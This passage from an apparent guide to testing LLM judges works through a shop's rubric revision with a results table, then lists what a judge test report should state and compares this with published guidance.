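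In the section on crossed designs, the judge passed 70% of the replies that left out the fee when criterion 2 read "The customer learns from it that opened items carry a fee." Suppose the shop adds an instruction to quote the sentence about the fee and to fail the reply if there isn't one. It then collects 200 new replies, makes two faulty copies of each, and grades them all under both rubrics. These are the numbers that pass:

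| Reply | Correct verdict | Old rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | 176 of 200 | 172 of 200 |
| Fee left out | Fail | 140 of 200 | 36 of 200 |
| Promise of a refund within two days | Fail | 20 of 200 | 44 of 200 |

After the repair, the judge catches 82% of the missing fees instead of 30%, as the shop wanted. The small drop in the first row could easily be noise. But the judge also misses more than twice as many false promises as before, perhaps because it now concentrates on finding the quotation. Overall accuracy rose from 69% to 82%, so that figure alone would have hidden the new weakness, as would a test with only the missing fee. The tester should therefore rerun the faults for every criterion, including those that nobody edited. The shop could next try grading criterion 3 in a separate request, and would need new replies to test that change.

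The tester should also rerun the harmless changes, such as bulleted lists and paraphrases, because an instruction to quote a sentence, for example, might lead the judge to fail a reply that gives the fee in a table. The tester should repeat the rewordings and reorderings of the rubric too, since the earlier results apply to a rubric the shop no longer uses.

### What a test report should state

Other people can use the results only if they know exactly what the tester tested. A report should give at least five things:

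- **Judge version.** This means the exact model release, its settings, the full prompt, the code that extracts the verdict and the dates of the test. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't become less accurate.
- **Rubric versions.** The report should include the full text of every version, with the reason for each change and the data that prompted it.
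- **Rejected perturbations.** If the shop made 212 copies without the fee and discarded 12 because another sentence still mentioned it, the report should say so. The tester should reject variants before running the judge, or it becomes tempting to discard the ones that the judge got wrong.
- **Repeat baseline.** The report should say how many identical requests the tester sent, on which items and over what period. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that metrics from exactly the same test changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next, so repeats sent within a single hour may understate the noise.
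- **Results by cell.** Each combination of output version and rubric version needs its own count, as in the shop's last table, with the correct verdict beside it.

Google's October guidance, as Lagonsin describes it, overlaps with only part of this list. It advises teams to check that the judge gives consistent scores to the same output, which provides a repeat baseline. It also advises comparing the judge's verdicts with those of experts using a chance-corrected measure, which catches a lenient judge that looks accurate only because most of the outputs are good. Finally, it recommends using several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by comparing at least two models on the same output. This can reveal problems when the models disagree, but not when they share a mistake.

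None of the three parts involves altering an output or a rubric, although the guidance warns that judges may favour longer answers or change their verdicts when the options are reordered. A team could therefore follow all the guidance and still not know whether its judge would detect a wrong return window.
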